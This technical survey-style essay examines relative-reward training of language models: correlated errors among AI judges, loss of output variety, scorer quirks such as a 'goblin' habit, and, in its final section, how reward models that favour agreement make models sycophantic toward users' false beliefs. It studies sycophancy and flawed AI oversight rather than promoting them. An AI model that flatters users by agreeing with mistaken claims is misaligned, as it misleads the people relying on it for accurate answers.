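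Training can also produce conformity without any motive on the model's part. Prendergast's worker shifts his report toward the boss's opinion because he has worked out that this benefits him. A policy can come to give the same report without that calculation, because samples that happen to lean toward the evaluator's opinion score higher and the update makes answers like them more common. A model that could reason about its grader might also act strategically. Unlike a strategist, training can strengthen only answers that the policy sometimes produces. In the forecasting model, the market learns to expect shading and corrects for it, but a reward model that developers leave unchanged during training makes no such correction.

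The assumption that the principal cannot see the signal also fails, at least in part. An employer has only the worker's report, but a developer can read the probability that a policy gives to each short answer, or estimate it by sampling when the answer follows a long chain of reasoning. These probabilities contain information that the chosen answer alone does not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models choosing between two options, where one assigns them probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and the other assigns 0.51 and 0.49. The models' top answers are opposite even though their probabilities are almost the same.

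Even so, a developer who can read every probability may not know which answers to trust. In the voting example, the policy splits 70 to 30 on both kinds of question, but the favoured answer is right on one kind and wrong on the other.

### Where private information is real

Samples from the same model have private signals when their prompts differ. The ten copies that read different witness statements had private signals even though their weights were identical. Copies also have them if each one searches a different set of documents or runs a different tool.

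*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classifies speakers in city council meetings using one model with three different inputs: a fixed set of examples, a set of examples that varies with time, and a sliding window. Alone, these were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. A majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, because the different inputs led to partly different mistakes. The gain over the best of the three is only one percentage point, which suggests that identical weights still produce many of the same mistakes from different inputs.

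A model may also have information that its evaluator lacks. Goel and colleagues studied this case by training larger models on the answers of smaller ones across 15 language tasks. The smaller models, already trained on these tasks, averaged about 79% accuracy. The larger models rose from about 75% to about 82.5% after training on those answers, surpassing the models that supervised them.

To find out where the improvement came from, Goel and colleagues also trained the larger models on the true answers, as a measure of what they were capable of. The student trained only on the supervisor's labels was right on 72% of the questions that the model trained on true answers got right and the supervisor got wrong, and on 42% of those where the reverse held. The student and supervisor therefore each had knowledge the other lacked, and the student kept much of its own despite training on the supervisor's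 mistakes. Students gained most on tasks where the two models' errors differed most. The students learned by imitating labels and not from rankings, but like Prendergast's worker, they were judged by a fallible supervisor.

### How much different models share

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, even though they have different weights and often different training data, so the evidence they provide is less independent than it might seem.

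*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even those with nothing obvious in common.

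In a simulation of hiring, twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set, about 20% got none. Part of the increase is legitimate, because some applicants are a worse fit for the job, but the models also shared errors relative to human ratings.

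Goel and colleagues used a stricter measure, because two accurate models will agree often just by being right:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models pick the same option if each draws from its own answer probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With four options and two models that each give the right answer an average probability of 0.7, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If the models agree 64% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.25. Across 130 models, $\kappa$ rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

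Later work suggests the pattern extends to newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked language models to judge which of two responses is better and compared their verdicts with trusted labels on 400 pairs.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
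| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Frontier and open-weight together | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The most accurate judges made the most similar mistakes, although they came from three different companies. Adding weaker judges to the six frontier models doubled the independent evidence, because the two groups made different mistakes. But a majority vote of the three best judges was still the most accurate, so independence has limited value when it comes from judges who are often wrong.

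*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on classifying pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other. The models' nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. By the same measure, human annotators' votes were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes. The correct answer was defined as whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements that the models share.

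Voting among models also helps much less when they make the same errors. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) fitted voting models to 174,384 votes from 28 language models. A voting model that allowed for correlated errors predicted committees' losses on new questions considerably better than one that assumed independent errors.

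Mixing models helps somewhat with estimates. In the work on Fermi problems, thirty answers from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, compared with 1.10 for thirty from the same model. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% relative to teams of each model alone, but no mixture did significantly better than the best model's own team. In their other paper, however, Fortuna and Bertalanič used a different set of models and found a mixed team of five that outperformed all its members on such problems.

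Nobody has established why the errors are so similar. Kohli could attribute only 7% to 14% of the gap in the sentence task to question difficulty, and adjusting for difficulty left the correlation between frontier judges almost unchanged on the 400 pairs. Wrong answer keys contribute a little. In the Fermi data, an audit flagged 5.5% of questions as possible labelling errors, and removing them changed the shared error by only about 5%. Common training text may also contribute, but these measurements cannot isolate its effect.

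Training on relative signals could also make models more alike. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with capability among instruction-tuned models, but instruction tuning combines many methods. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect directly by training three open-weight judges with GRPO. The error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. However, the training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 pairs, and the direction of the change depended on which base models they included. The result is weak evidence against the idea that brief GRPO training makes models alike, and almost no evidence about full-scale training.

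### Exchange and competition in one experiment

When one model learns from another, it could benefit from the other model's information or from the incentive to beat it. *Competitive Cross-Model RL with Implicit Rival Grading of Reasoning* (2026) introduces a training method, Agon, that varies the two separately. One model writes eight solutions to each mathematics problem. For each solution, a second model reads a summary without the final answer, then writes its own solution. The models swap roles at every step.

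In the cooperative version, the second model earns two points for a correct answer, checked against an answer key. In the competitive version, it earns a third point if the solution it read was wrong. The table shows how a small model performed on 300 new problems after each kind of training.

| Training | What the model reads | Bonus for beating a rival | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Only the problem | No | 30% |
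| Competition with a hidden rival | Only the problem | Yes, but without effect | 32% |
| Self-refinement | Its own earlier attempt | No | 32% |
| Cooperative exchange | The other model's attempt | No | 46% |
| Exchange with competition | The other model's attempt | Yes | 61% |

The group-relative formula removes the bonus's effect in the second row. All eight answers are paired with the same hidden solution. If that solution is wrong, every correct answer gets three points instead of two, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. With three correct answers out of eight, each gets an advantage of +1.29 in either case. The bonus can affect training only if the eight answers are paired with different hidden solutions, some right and some wrong.

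Subtracting the rival's score from the model's own also made little difference. The result was 49%, compared with 46% for plain cooperation. The model cannot change what its rival has already written, so the subtraction gives it nothing new to learn.

The reported gains were 16 points from exchange and another 15 from competition. The first figure probably overstates the effect of exchange, because the models that exchanged solutions had two attempts at each test problem and ordinary GRPO had one. A GRPO model that revised its own first attempt solved about 35%. The second comparison is better controlled, since the two versions differ only in the reward, but the bonus may help only because it gives more weight to success in difficult cases. Each result comes from a single training run, and for the paired models the experimenters reported whichever order of the two did better on the test problems.

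The experiment is also limited as evidence about private signals. The two models were small sets of adjustable weights on top of the same frozen model and started out almost identical, and nobody measured whether they developed different blind spots. The second model certainly had a different text to read for each attempt. The reward favoured it for being right where that text was wrong and gave it nothing just for agreeing with its rival.

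### When random samples carry evidence

Samples from one policy on one prompt can sometimes have information that the others lack. Suppose that one of the eight samples checks whether its product, 398, is divisible by 4, as any multiple of 24 must be. It is not, so the sample rejects it. All eight samples had the knowledge to make this check, but only one used it, so its result is, for practical purposes, a private signal. The economists' agents reason perfectly, so they would all have made the check and its result would not have been private.

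There is good evidence that repeated sampling finds correct answers that a single attempt would miss. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 models on a set of school mathematics problems and found that a single sample solved 34.3% of them, while at least one of thirty samples solved 54.4%. Voting among the samples achieved almost none of this gain. The prompts asked for the answer before the explanation, so most of the models could not use a chain of reasoning to reach the answer.

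Accuracy on the same problems rose by more than 26 points once the samples could read earlier responses and revise their answers, and the gain was the same with one peer as with 29. Much of the gain probably came from the chance to reason before answering, since a single sample with five times the usual length limit gained 12.4 points without any peers.

There must also be a way to pick out the sample that found the evidence. A vote can do this if the right answers agree while the wrong ones scatter. A right answer with a probability of only 0.3 easily beats seven wrong answers with 0.1 each, but it loses on a yes-or-no question, where all the errors fall on the same option. Averaging works less well than voting. On the Fermi problems, at least one of thirty estimates came within a factor of ten on 57.3% of questions, but their average did so on only 33.4%, barely above the 31.6% for a single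 estimate.

An outside scorer can reward a finding even if it is rare. If one sample in eight reaches 408 because it ran the divisibility check, a scorer with an answer key rewards that sample, and the weight update makes its line of reasoning more likely in every later sample. Without a scorer, the developer has to get evidence of quality from the samples themselves. Peer prediction tries to do this by rewarding reports according to what they reveal about other people's reports, but it also depends on the reports containing different signals.

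## Whether ranking by itself pulls outputs together

Training with an answer key is a fair test of whether comparison alone produces consensus, because the key scores each answer without regard to how many others agree with it. If group-relative advantages still favoured the most common answer, the comparison would have to be the cause.

### Subtracting the group average

GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so it makes each sampled answer more or less likely in proportion to a number. Suppose that number is the reward. Suppose also that the policy can only answer 408 or 398, gives 408 a probability of 0.375, and has one adjustable parameter, the log odds of 408. Before scaling by the learning rate, the standard update changes this parameter by 0.625 times the reward after a sample of 408, and by −0.375 times the reward after a sample of 398.

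| What the developer does to the rewards | Change after a 408 | Change after a 398 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them at 1 and 0 | +0.625 | 0 | +0.234 |
| Subtracts the average, 0.375 | +0.391 | +0.141 | +0.234 |
| Adds 100 to both | +63.1 | −37.5 | +0.234 |

The average change is the same in every row. Adding 100 makes single updates wildly erratic, and subtracting the average makes them steadier, but neither alters where the policy goes in the long run. The reason is that probabilities always add up to one. If every answer receives the same bonus $b$, the attempts to make each of them more likely cancel:

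$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(y) \;=\; b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) \;=\; b\, \nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, and $\nabla$ is the gradient, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that increases a quantity fastest.

GRPO subtracts a group average that includes the reward of the sample being judged. This subtraction multiplies the expected update by $(G-1)/G$, or seven eighths in a group of eight, without changing its direction. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the advantages in a group always sum to zero and concludes that the gradient stays unbiased. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the subtraction shrinks the expected update and the paper's method also divides by the standard deviation.

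GRPO averages the samples' scores, not their answers, and subtracts that average from each score. When samples are scored against an answer key, they get no credit for resembling each other, and subtracting the same number from every score cannot add such credit.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Division needs more care. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the expected update is

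$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \;=\; \nabla\, \big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

Davis and Recht derived this objective in their 2025 paper *What Is the Objective of Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning?* The division changes what training maximizes from the average of $p$ over all prompts to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Both averages rise with $p$, so the best strategy on any one prompt is still to answer it correctly every time.

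The division changes how much each prompt counts, but it cannot turn a wrong answer into the preferred one. It multiplies the gradient by 2 on a prompt that the policy gets right half the time, and by about 10 on one that it gets right 1% or 99% of the time. All the prompts share one set of weights, so progress on one may hinder progress on another, and the multiplier can affect which prompts a small model learns to do well on.

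In *What Is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), Vojnovic and Yun found that GRPO with the usual KL penalty balances rewards against starting probabilities differently from the exponential formula of standard RLHF. With either method, answers with equal rewards keep their starting proportions relative to each other.

### A group of eight with two right answers

Suppose two of the eight samples give the right answer, 408, and the other six are wrong. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update pushes each right answer up three times as hard as it pushes each wrong one down. In the earlier group with six right answers, each had an advantage of only +0.58. A right answer thus gets a stronger push when it is rare, which is the opposite of herding.

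Each of the six wrong answers has an advantage of −0.58, whether they are all 398 or six different numbers. A signal that rewarded consensus would have to assign different advantages in the two cases.

However, if 408 has a probability of only 5%, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no 408, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Rare correct answers may therefore spread slowly or not at all, because they are sampled too rarely, not because wrong answers outnumber them.

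### What ranks discard

Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't distinguish slightly better answers from much better ones. With finer scores, how a developer turns a comparison into a reward can change which output wins.

Suppose a model can tell two kinds of joke. A is a stock joke that always scores 0.6. B is an original joke that falls a little flat 60% of the time, scoring 0.5, and is very funny the other 40%, scoring 2.0. B has the higher average score, 1.1, but it loses 60% of its comparisons with A. Now suppose a group contains one B and seven As.

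| How the group's scores become a signal | Average advantage of B | Average advantage of each A |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus the group average | +0.44 | −0.06 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | −0.53 | +0.08 |
| Ranks only, spaced from +2 to −2 | −0.40 | +0.06 |
| One point for the best joke, minus the average | +0.28 | −0.04 |

In the last row, B wins the point whenever it is funny, which is 40% of the time, while the seven As share the remaining 60%, or under 9% each. Like the winner-take-all forecasting contest, this rule rewards outputs that differ from the rest. It favours an output that is occasionally outstanding, whereas ranks favour one that is usually better. Both rules are purely relative, so the effect of "relative reward" on originality depends on how the developer computes it.

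The second row uses GRPO's usual formula, and its result agrees with ranking. When only one member of a group of eight differs from the rest, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of +2.65 if it is ahead by 1.4 points and −2.65 if it is behind by 0.1, so the size of the gap has no effect. B is behind more often than it is ahead, so its average advantage is negative. In a group of two, the formula always gives the better output +1 and the worse one −1, which is why Vojnovic and Yun could describe GRPO with groups of two as learning from pairwise comparisons.

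Which joke the formula favours also depends on how common B already is. With two Bs and six As in the group, the average advantage of each B rises to +0.15. Averaged over all the groups of eight that a policy would draw, the update pushes B down if the policy produces it less than about 16% of the time and up otherwise. Two policies with the same scorer could thus drift toward different jokes, depending on how often each already produced B. Ranks favour A and undivided scores favour B, whatever the mixture.

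This is the closest that comparison by itself comes to herding in these examples, and it happens only when scores vary for the same kind of output. If B always scored 1.1, it would beat A in every group under every rule in the table. No sample copies another; the division exaggerates B's frequent small defeats and plays down its occasional large wins.

Choi and colleagues discard the size of a win because they distrust it. In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested how far such scores can be trusted, using creative writing that experts had graded from 1 to 5. They asked one language model both to score single pieces and to compare pairs. Its scores were almost unrelated to the experts' grades, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that ranking pieces by those scores is 4.5 times as noisy as comparing them directly.

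Ranks were the better signal for this judge, but both signals were weak. In its comparisons, the model agreed with the experts on 55% of pairs one grade apart, 64% of pairs two or three grades apart, and 56% of pairs four grades apart, where the choice should have been easiest. The figure of 4.5 is also fragile, because it comes from dividing by a slope close to zero (0.028).

### Four methods that train on wins and ranks

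If ranking made outputs converge, the natural place to look would be in systems that train on little else. Four recent methods do so.

| Method | What earns reward | One result | Measured the variety of outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOPO | Rank within a group of eight, by a reward model's scores | Beat GRPO in 46% to 61% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model | No |
| RRC | Number of wins against the other samples, or against fixed reference answers | 41.3% on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, against 35.8% with probability scores | No |
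| RLRR | Rank, with or without a correctness check | 55.4% on mathematics, against 53.4% for GRPO | No |
| Elo-Evolve | Beating an answer by an outside model of similar strength | 38.0% on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, against 37.4% with scores | No, only the variety of opponents |

All four report better results than their baselines. None compared how many different answers a model gives to one prompt before and after training, so they provide no direct evidence for or against diversity loss. They offer some evidence about what ranks contribute, though some of the gains have explanations other than the information in the ranks.

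GOPO seems to owe much of its speed to larger steps. With eight samples, its rank-based advantages have an average square of 1.71, compared with exactly 1 for GRPO, so each update tends to move the policy further. On summarization with the largest model, GOPO reached both GRPO's final reward and GRPO's final KL divergence (the distance from the starting policy) at step 100 of 200. For the middle-sized model, it reached both at step 125 of 250, and for the smallest, at steps 250 and 275 of 500, respectively. GOPO may therefore have made similar changes to the policy in half as many steps, and GRPO with a larger step size might have done the same. A ranking method could lose diversity simply because it applies more optimization pressure.

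*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLRR. In one version, an answer earns the usual point if it is correct, plus a bonus of up to 0.1 for a high rank. The bonus makes rewards differ within groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which ordinary GRPO cannot learn from. In the later stages of training, fewer than 40% of GRPO's groups contained both right and wrong answers. Another rule limits the penalty a correct answer can receive for ranking below other correct answers to a negligible amount.

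Niu and colleagues also ran a control that ranked correct answers above wrong ones but ordered the answers within each set randomly instead of by the reward model. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with the random order and 38.0% with the reward model's order. About 70% of the gain over GRPO therefore came without any information about which correct answer was better. The gaps are small and may be partly due to chance, but they give reason to doubt that finer judgements of quality explain the whole improvement.

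Their writing experiment separates the effect of ranks from that of the evaluator. Replacing a reward model's scores with ranks raised the overall mark from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model, and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. Switching to a reward model that Niu and colleagues had trained to rank several answers together raised it to 81.3. Umer and colleagues kept group-relative advantages but replaced a single score with three separate dimensions of preference, and added a controller that intervenes when one dimension starts to dominate. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 41.9% to 56.5%. In both cases, changing what the comparison measures had a much larger effect than replacing scores with ranks did in the writing experiment.

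### Wins against peers and wins against outsiders

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) deals with a reward model that writes out its reasoning and then names the better of two answers. Such a model tends to be nearly certain of its verdict, so its probabilities are a poor measure of how much better the winner is. One version of the method compares each of eight samples with the other seven and gives it 0.1 points per win. The other compares the samples with eight fixed answers from a reference policy. Counting wins turns yes-or-no verdicts into a graded score, and it beat averaging the probabilities even when both methods called the reward model equally often.

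Ranking samples against their peers does not by itself reward conformity, because a sample earns points for beating the others and resembling them does not help it do that. The makeup of the group can still affect which sample wins if the evaluator's preferences are circular. Suppose it prefers brief answers to detailed ones, detailed answers to funny ones, and funny answers to brief ones. In a group of six brief answers, one detailed and one funny, the funny answer wins six comparisons, more than any other. In a group of six detailed answers, one brief and one funny, the brief answer wins the most, also with six.

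Circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are an exception to the rule that peers can change which answer ranks higher only when the reward is for agreeing with them. That rule assumes that each output has its own score. With circular preferences, the winner depends on what the other outputs are, even when the evaluator's preferences stay the same. The signal pushes outputs away from the crowd because it favours whatever beats the most common answer. Umer and colleagues include circular preferences in their model because human judgements contain them. Wang and colleagues remove them in one variant by finding a consistent order that overrules as few verdicts as possible.

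Fixed reference answers avoid the dependence on peers. Wang and colleagues recommend them because opponents drawn from the current policy improve as it does, so the same answer can earn a lower reward later in training. Fixed answers did about as well or better in most of their tests, with less computation. Adding more helped at first, but 256 were no better than a few dozen and sometimes slightly worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that the extra answers were too alike to add information, though they did not measure this.

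Elo-Evolve uses only outside opponents. It tracks strength with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and tends to pick opponents whose ratings are close to the policy's. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy with 7 billion parameters against three larger or newer models. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.04 to 7.82 late in training. They attribute the drop to the policy adapting to its main opponent, which had itself deteriorated. If this explanation were right, it would be evidence of convergence on a peer.

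That explanation does not fit the method of Zhao and colleagues, who generated and stored all the opponents' answers in advance, so no opponent could get worse. The scores they cite, which fell from 8.15 to 7.86, are for a policy trained only against that opponent. A likelier explanation is that both policies declined after long training against the same answers under the same judge. Training against a much weaker opponent, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not make the policy worse either. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.6% to 37.2% in the first 100 steps.

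### Why outputs lose variety after training

Language models often become more repetitive when developers train them on preferences. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF made a model's outputs for a given prompt less varied than training on example answers did. Unlike GRPO, their algorithm did not compare samples within a group, which is one reason to look for causes other than that kind of ranking.

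#### Concentration from any reward

Outputs can converge even when the evaluator has no preference between correct methods. Suppose a policy solves a problem by a common correct method 30% of the time, solves it by a rarer correct method 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the remaining 60%. An answer key rewards both correct methods equally, but the common one still gains probability faster because the policy samples it three times as often and each sample reinforces it.

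We can calculate the outcome exactly for a policy that has a separate parameter for each method, follows its average update in small steps, and has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. When it reaches 99% accuracy, it uses the common method in 95% of its answers and the rare one in 4%, so the ratio between them has grown from 3 to 1 to about 24 to 1.

This loss of variety occurs because the policy learns from its own samples, not because of ranking. Unaltered rewards of 1 and 0 produce exactly the same training path, as does the group-relative formula with groups of any size. At the ideal end point with a KL penalty, the two methods would keep their ratio of 3 to 1, so the loss comes from the path training takes. Real networks share parameters across methods and prompts, and may concentrate more or less than this. Korbak and colleagues' result about unpenalized maximization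 concerns a different case, in which the scores differ and the ideal end point itself has no variety.

#### A taste for typical text

*Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper by Zhang, Yu, Chong and colleagues, attributes the convergence of outputs to evaluators' tendency to like text that is familiar and easy to process, which it calls typicality bias. In a set of human ratings, annotators tended to prefer the response to which an untuned language model assigned a higher probability, even when they had rated both responses equally correct.

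The optimum formula shows how such a taste reduces variety. Suppose the reward for a response is its true quality plus $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its probability under the starting policy. If several responses are equally good, the best policy is

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty and $\propto$ means "in proportion to". When $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, training raises every starting probability to the third power and rescales. A 60/40 split between two equally good jokes becomes 77/23, since 0.6³ is 0.216 and 0.4³ is 0.064. Unlike the drift toward the common method, this loss remains at the ideal end point, and better algorithms would only reach it sooner.

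The evaluator scores each response without access to the other samples, so replacing them all would not change the score. The result can still look like conformity, because the evaluator happens to favour probable responses, which are also the ones that most other samples give.

The paper's remedy was to ask a model for several responses with their probabilities instead of a single response. This raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 without further training. The trained models had evidently kept much of their variety, even though ordinary requests no longer elicited it.

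#### Similar outputs from different models

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues, also from 2025, studied open-ended questions with many acceptable answers. Models repeated themselves, and different models gave strikingly similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

Comparison within a training group cannot easily explain why different companies' models call time a river. GRPO compares samples from one policy, so it gives one company's model no information about another's outputs. But the companies train on overlapping internet text and sometimes on one another's outputs, and they use similar evaluators. Any of these could lead separate models to the same metaphor. Although calling time a river is not an error, the similarity is therefore more like a shared error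 than like herding.

Jiang and colleagues also found that reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about responses of similar overall quality. An evaluator that cannot represent differing tastes will tend to favor one of them, which is another reason to suspect that evaluators contribute to the similarity of outputs. But the survey compares finished models, so it cannot show how much of the similarity comes from their evaluators, their training text or the pressure of training.

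If pressure is the cause, variety should fall even when responses are graded against an answer key, and fall further as the policy moves further from its starting point. Typicality bias should instead lead the reward model to give higher scores to more probable responses of equal quality. To isolate the effect of ranking, a developer would have to train one policy on ranks and another on the same scores without ranks, stop both at the same KL divergence, and count their distinct outputs. The GOPO experiments came close because they recorded the KL divergence of both policies, but they did not include a count of distinct outputs.

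#### Goblins

A small preference in a scorer can have a large effect on what a model writes. *Where the goblins came from*, a 2026 post by OpenAI, describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The post traces the habit largely to training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The reward meant to encourage a playful style tended to score responses with creature words above responses without them. That personality produced only a small fraction of ChatGPT's responses but most of its mentions of goblins.

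Even a weak preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose 1% of responses contain a goblin, and the scorer gives those responses an extra 0.1 points. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the optimum formula multiplies their odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so goblins appear in 7% of responses. Halving $\beta$ raises that to 36%.

The habit also spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only within it. OpenAI identified one way this happened. Responses with goblins scored well, some of them were reused as training examples, and the next model became even more likely to mention goblins. Because goblins were rare at the start, these responses could not have earned their reward by matching the majority, and training made goblins common because the scorer favored them.

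## Ranking by an evaluator's judgement, and sycophancy

A scorer can favour agreement with the user, just as OpenAI's scorer favoured goblins. Favouring agreement does more harm, because users often ask about things they have got wrong. One test prompt from Shapira and colleagues asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and the user adds that he thinks it can but isn't sure. The answer is no, and a model can either tell him so or agree with him.

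### From a rater's choice to a model's answer

Suppose human raters compare an answer to this prompt that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, and 62% choose the one that agrees, perhaps because it sounds kinder. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 62% chance of winning means a score lead of 0.5 points. A reward model that fits these comparisons therefore scores the agreeing answer 0.5 points higher than the correcting one. This difference is the reward tilt on this prompt.

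Suppose also that the starting policy agrees with the false claim in 30% of its answers. Let the pressure $b$, which is the inverse of the weight on the KL penalty, be 2. The optimum formula then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{2 \times 0.5}$, or about 2.72. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.16, so the trained policy agrees in about 54% of its answers, up from 30%.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, and let $r$ be the answer's reward. The change in the probability of agreement is

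$$P_{\text{trained}}(\text{agree}) - P_{\text{start}}(\text{agree}) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(A,\; e^{br}\big)}{\operatorname{E}\big[e^{br}\big]}$$

The covariance and the average in the denominator are taken over the starting policy's answers. The factor $e^{br}$ is an answer's weight in the optimum formula, so agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers have larger weights on average than correcting ones. In the example, the weights are 2.72 and 1, the covariance is 0.36 and the average weight is 1.52, so agreement rises by 24 percentage points.

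The covariance also depends on how evenly the starting policy is split between agreeing and correcting, because it equals the share of agreeing answers, times the share of correcting answers, times the difference between their average weights. A reward tilt therefore increases agreement most on questions where the policy already gives both kinds of answer often. If the policy had agreed in only 1% of its answers, the same tilt and pressure would have raised that to 2.7%.

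Under weak pressure, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Strong pressure can reverse the result, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few answers with very high rewards. Suppose every correction earns 1 point, while one in ten agreeing answers earns 3 points and the rest earn nothing. Agreeing answers average only 0.3 points, so weak pressure reduces agreement, but strong pressure increases it because the highest-scoring answers are agreeing ones.

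| Pressure | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 30% |
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 71% |

A developer who trained lightly with this reward model would conclude that it reduces sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues give the reverse example, in which a few outstanding corrections prevail once the pressure is high enough.

Best-of-$N$ selection follows a similar rule, except that only the order of the rewards counts, so a tiny preference can have a very large effect if it is consistent. Suppose every agreeing answer outscores every correction by 0.01 points. Training at pressure 2 would raise agreement only from 30% to 30.4%. But the best of eight samples agrees unless all eight are corrections, so it agrees 94% of the time.

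### Which comparisons create the tilt

Raters compare all sorts of pairs, but a comparison between two agreeing answers reveals nothing about whether raters prefer agreement to correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a statistic on mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. For each pair, take the probability $P$ that raters choose the agreeing answer and convert it to log odds, then average over the pairs:

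$$B = \operatorname{E}\left[\log \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

If some set of scores can reproduce all the raters' choice probabilities, $B$ is exactly the reward tilt. In the example above, $P$ was 62% and $B$ was 0.5.

Because $B$ averages log odds, a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed comparisons, yet $B$ is −0.09, and the reward model scores them slightly lower on average. This keeps agreement from rising only under very weak pressure. Training soon drives out the fawning answers and keeps the agreeing ones that raters like, and at pressure 1 agreement rises from 30% to 37%.

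Often no set of scores fits the raters' choices exactly, for instance when their preferences are circular. The sign of $B$ can then be misleading. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which $B$ is +0.32 but the fitted reward model has a tilt of −0.07. They also prove that a large enough $B$ is still reliable. If all actual and predicted probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by one percentage point on average, the tilt is at most 0.11 below $B$.

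The same raters may reward agreement with a user who holds one view and with another who holds the opposite view, so this bias differs from a preference for one side of a debate. A developer can't remove it by collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides, because the reward model would still learn to score responses higher when they agree with the user.

### How often reward models favour agreement

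Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt in real reward models by adding pressure from the user to factual questions from public benchmarks. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others the user asks whether the model is sure of its first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to stick to the facts. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers.

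Agreement received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour by applying best-of-$N$ selection to a separate model's answers to the same prompts. As $N$ grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt, which made the model more sycophantic, and less often on prompts with a negative tilt, which made it more truthful.

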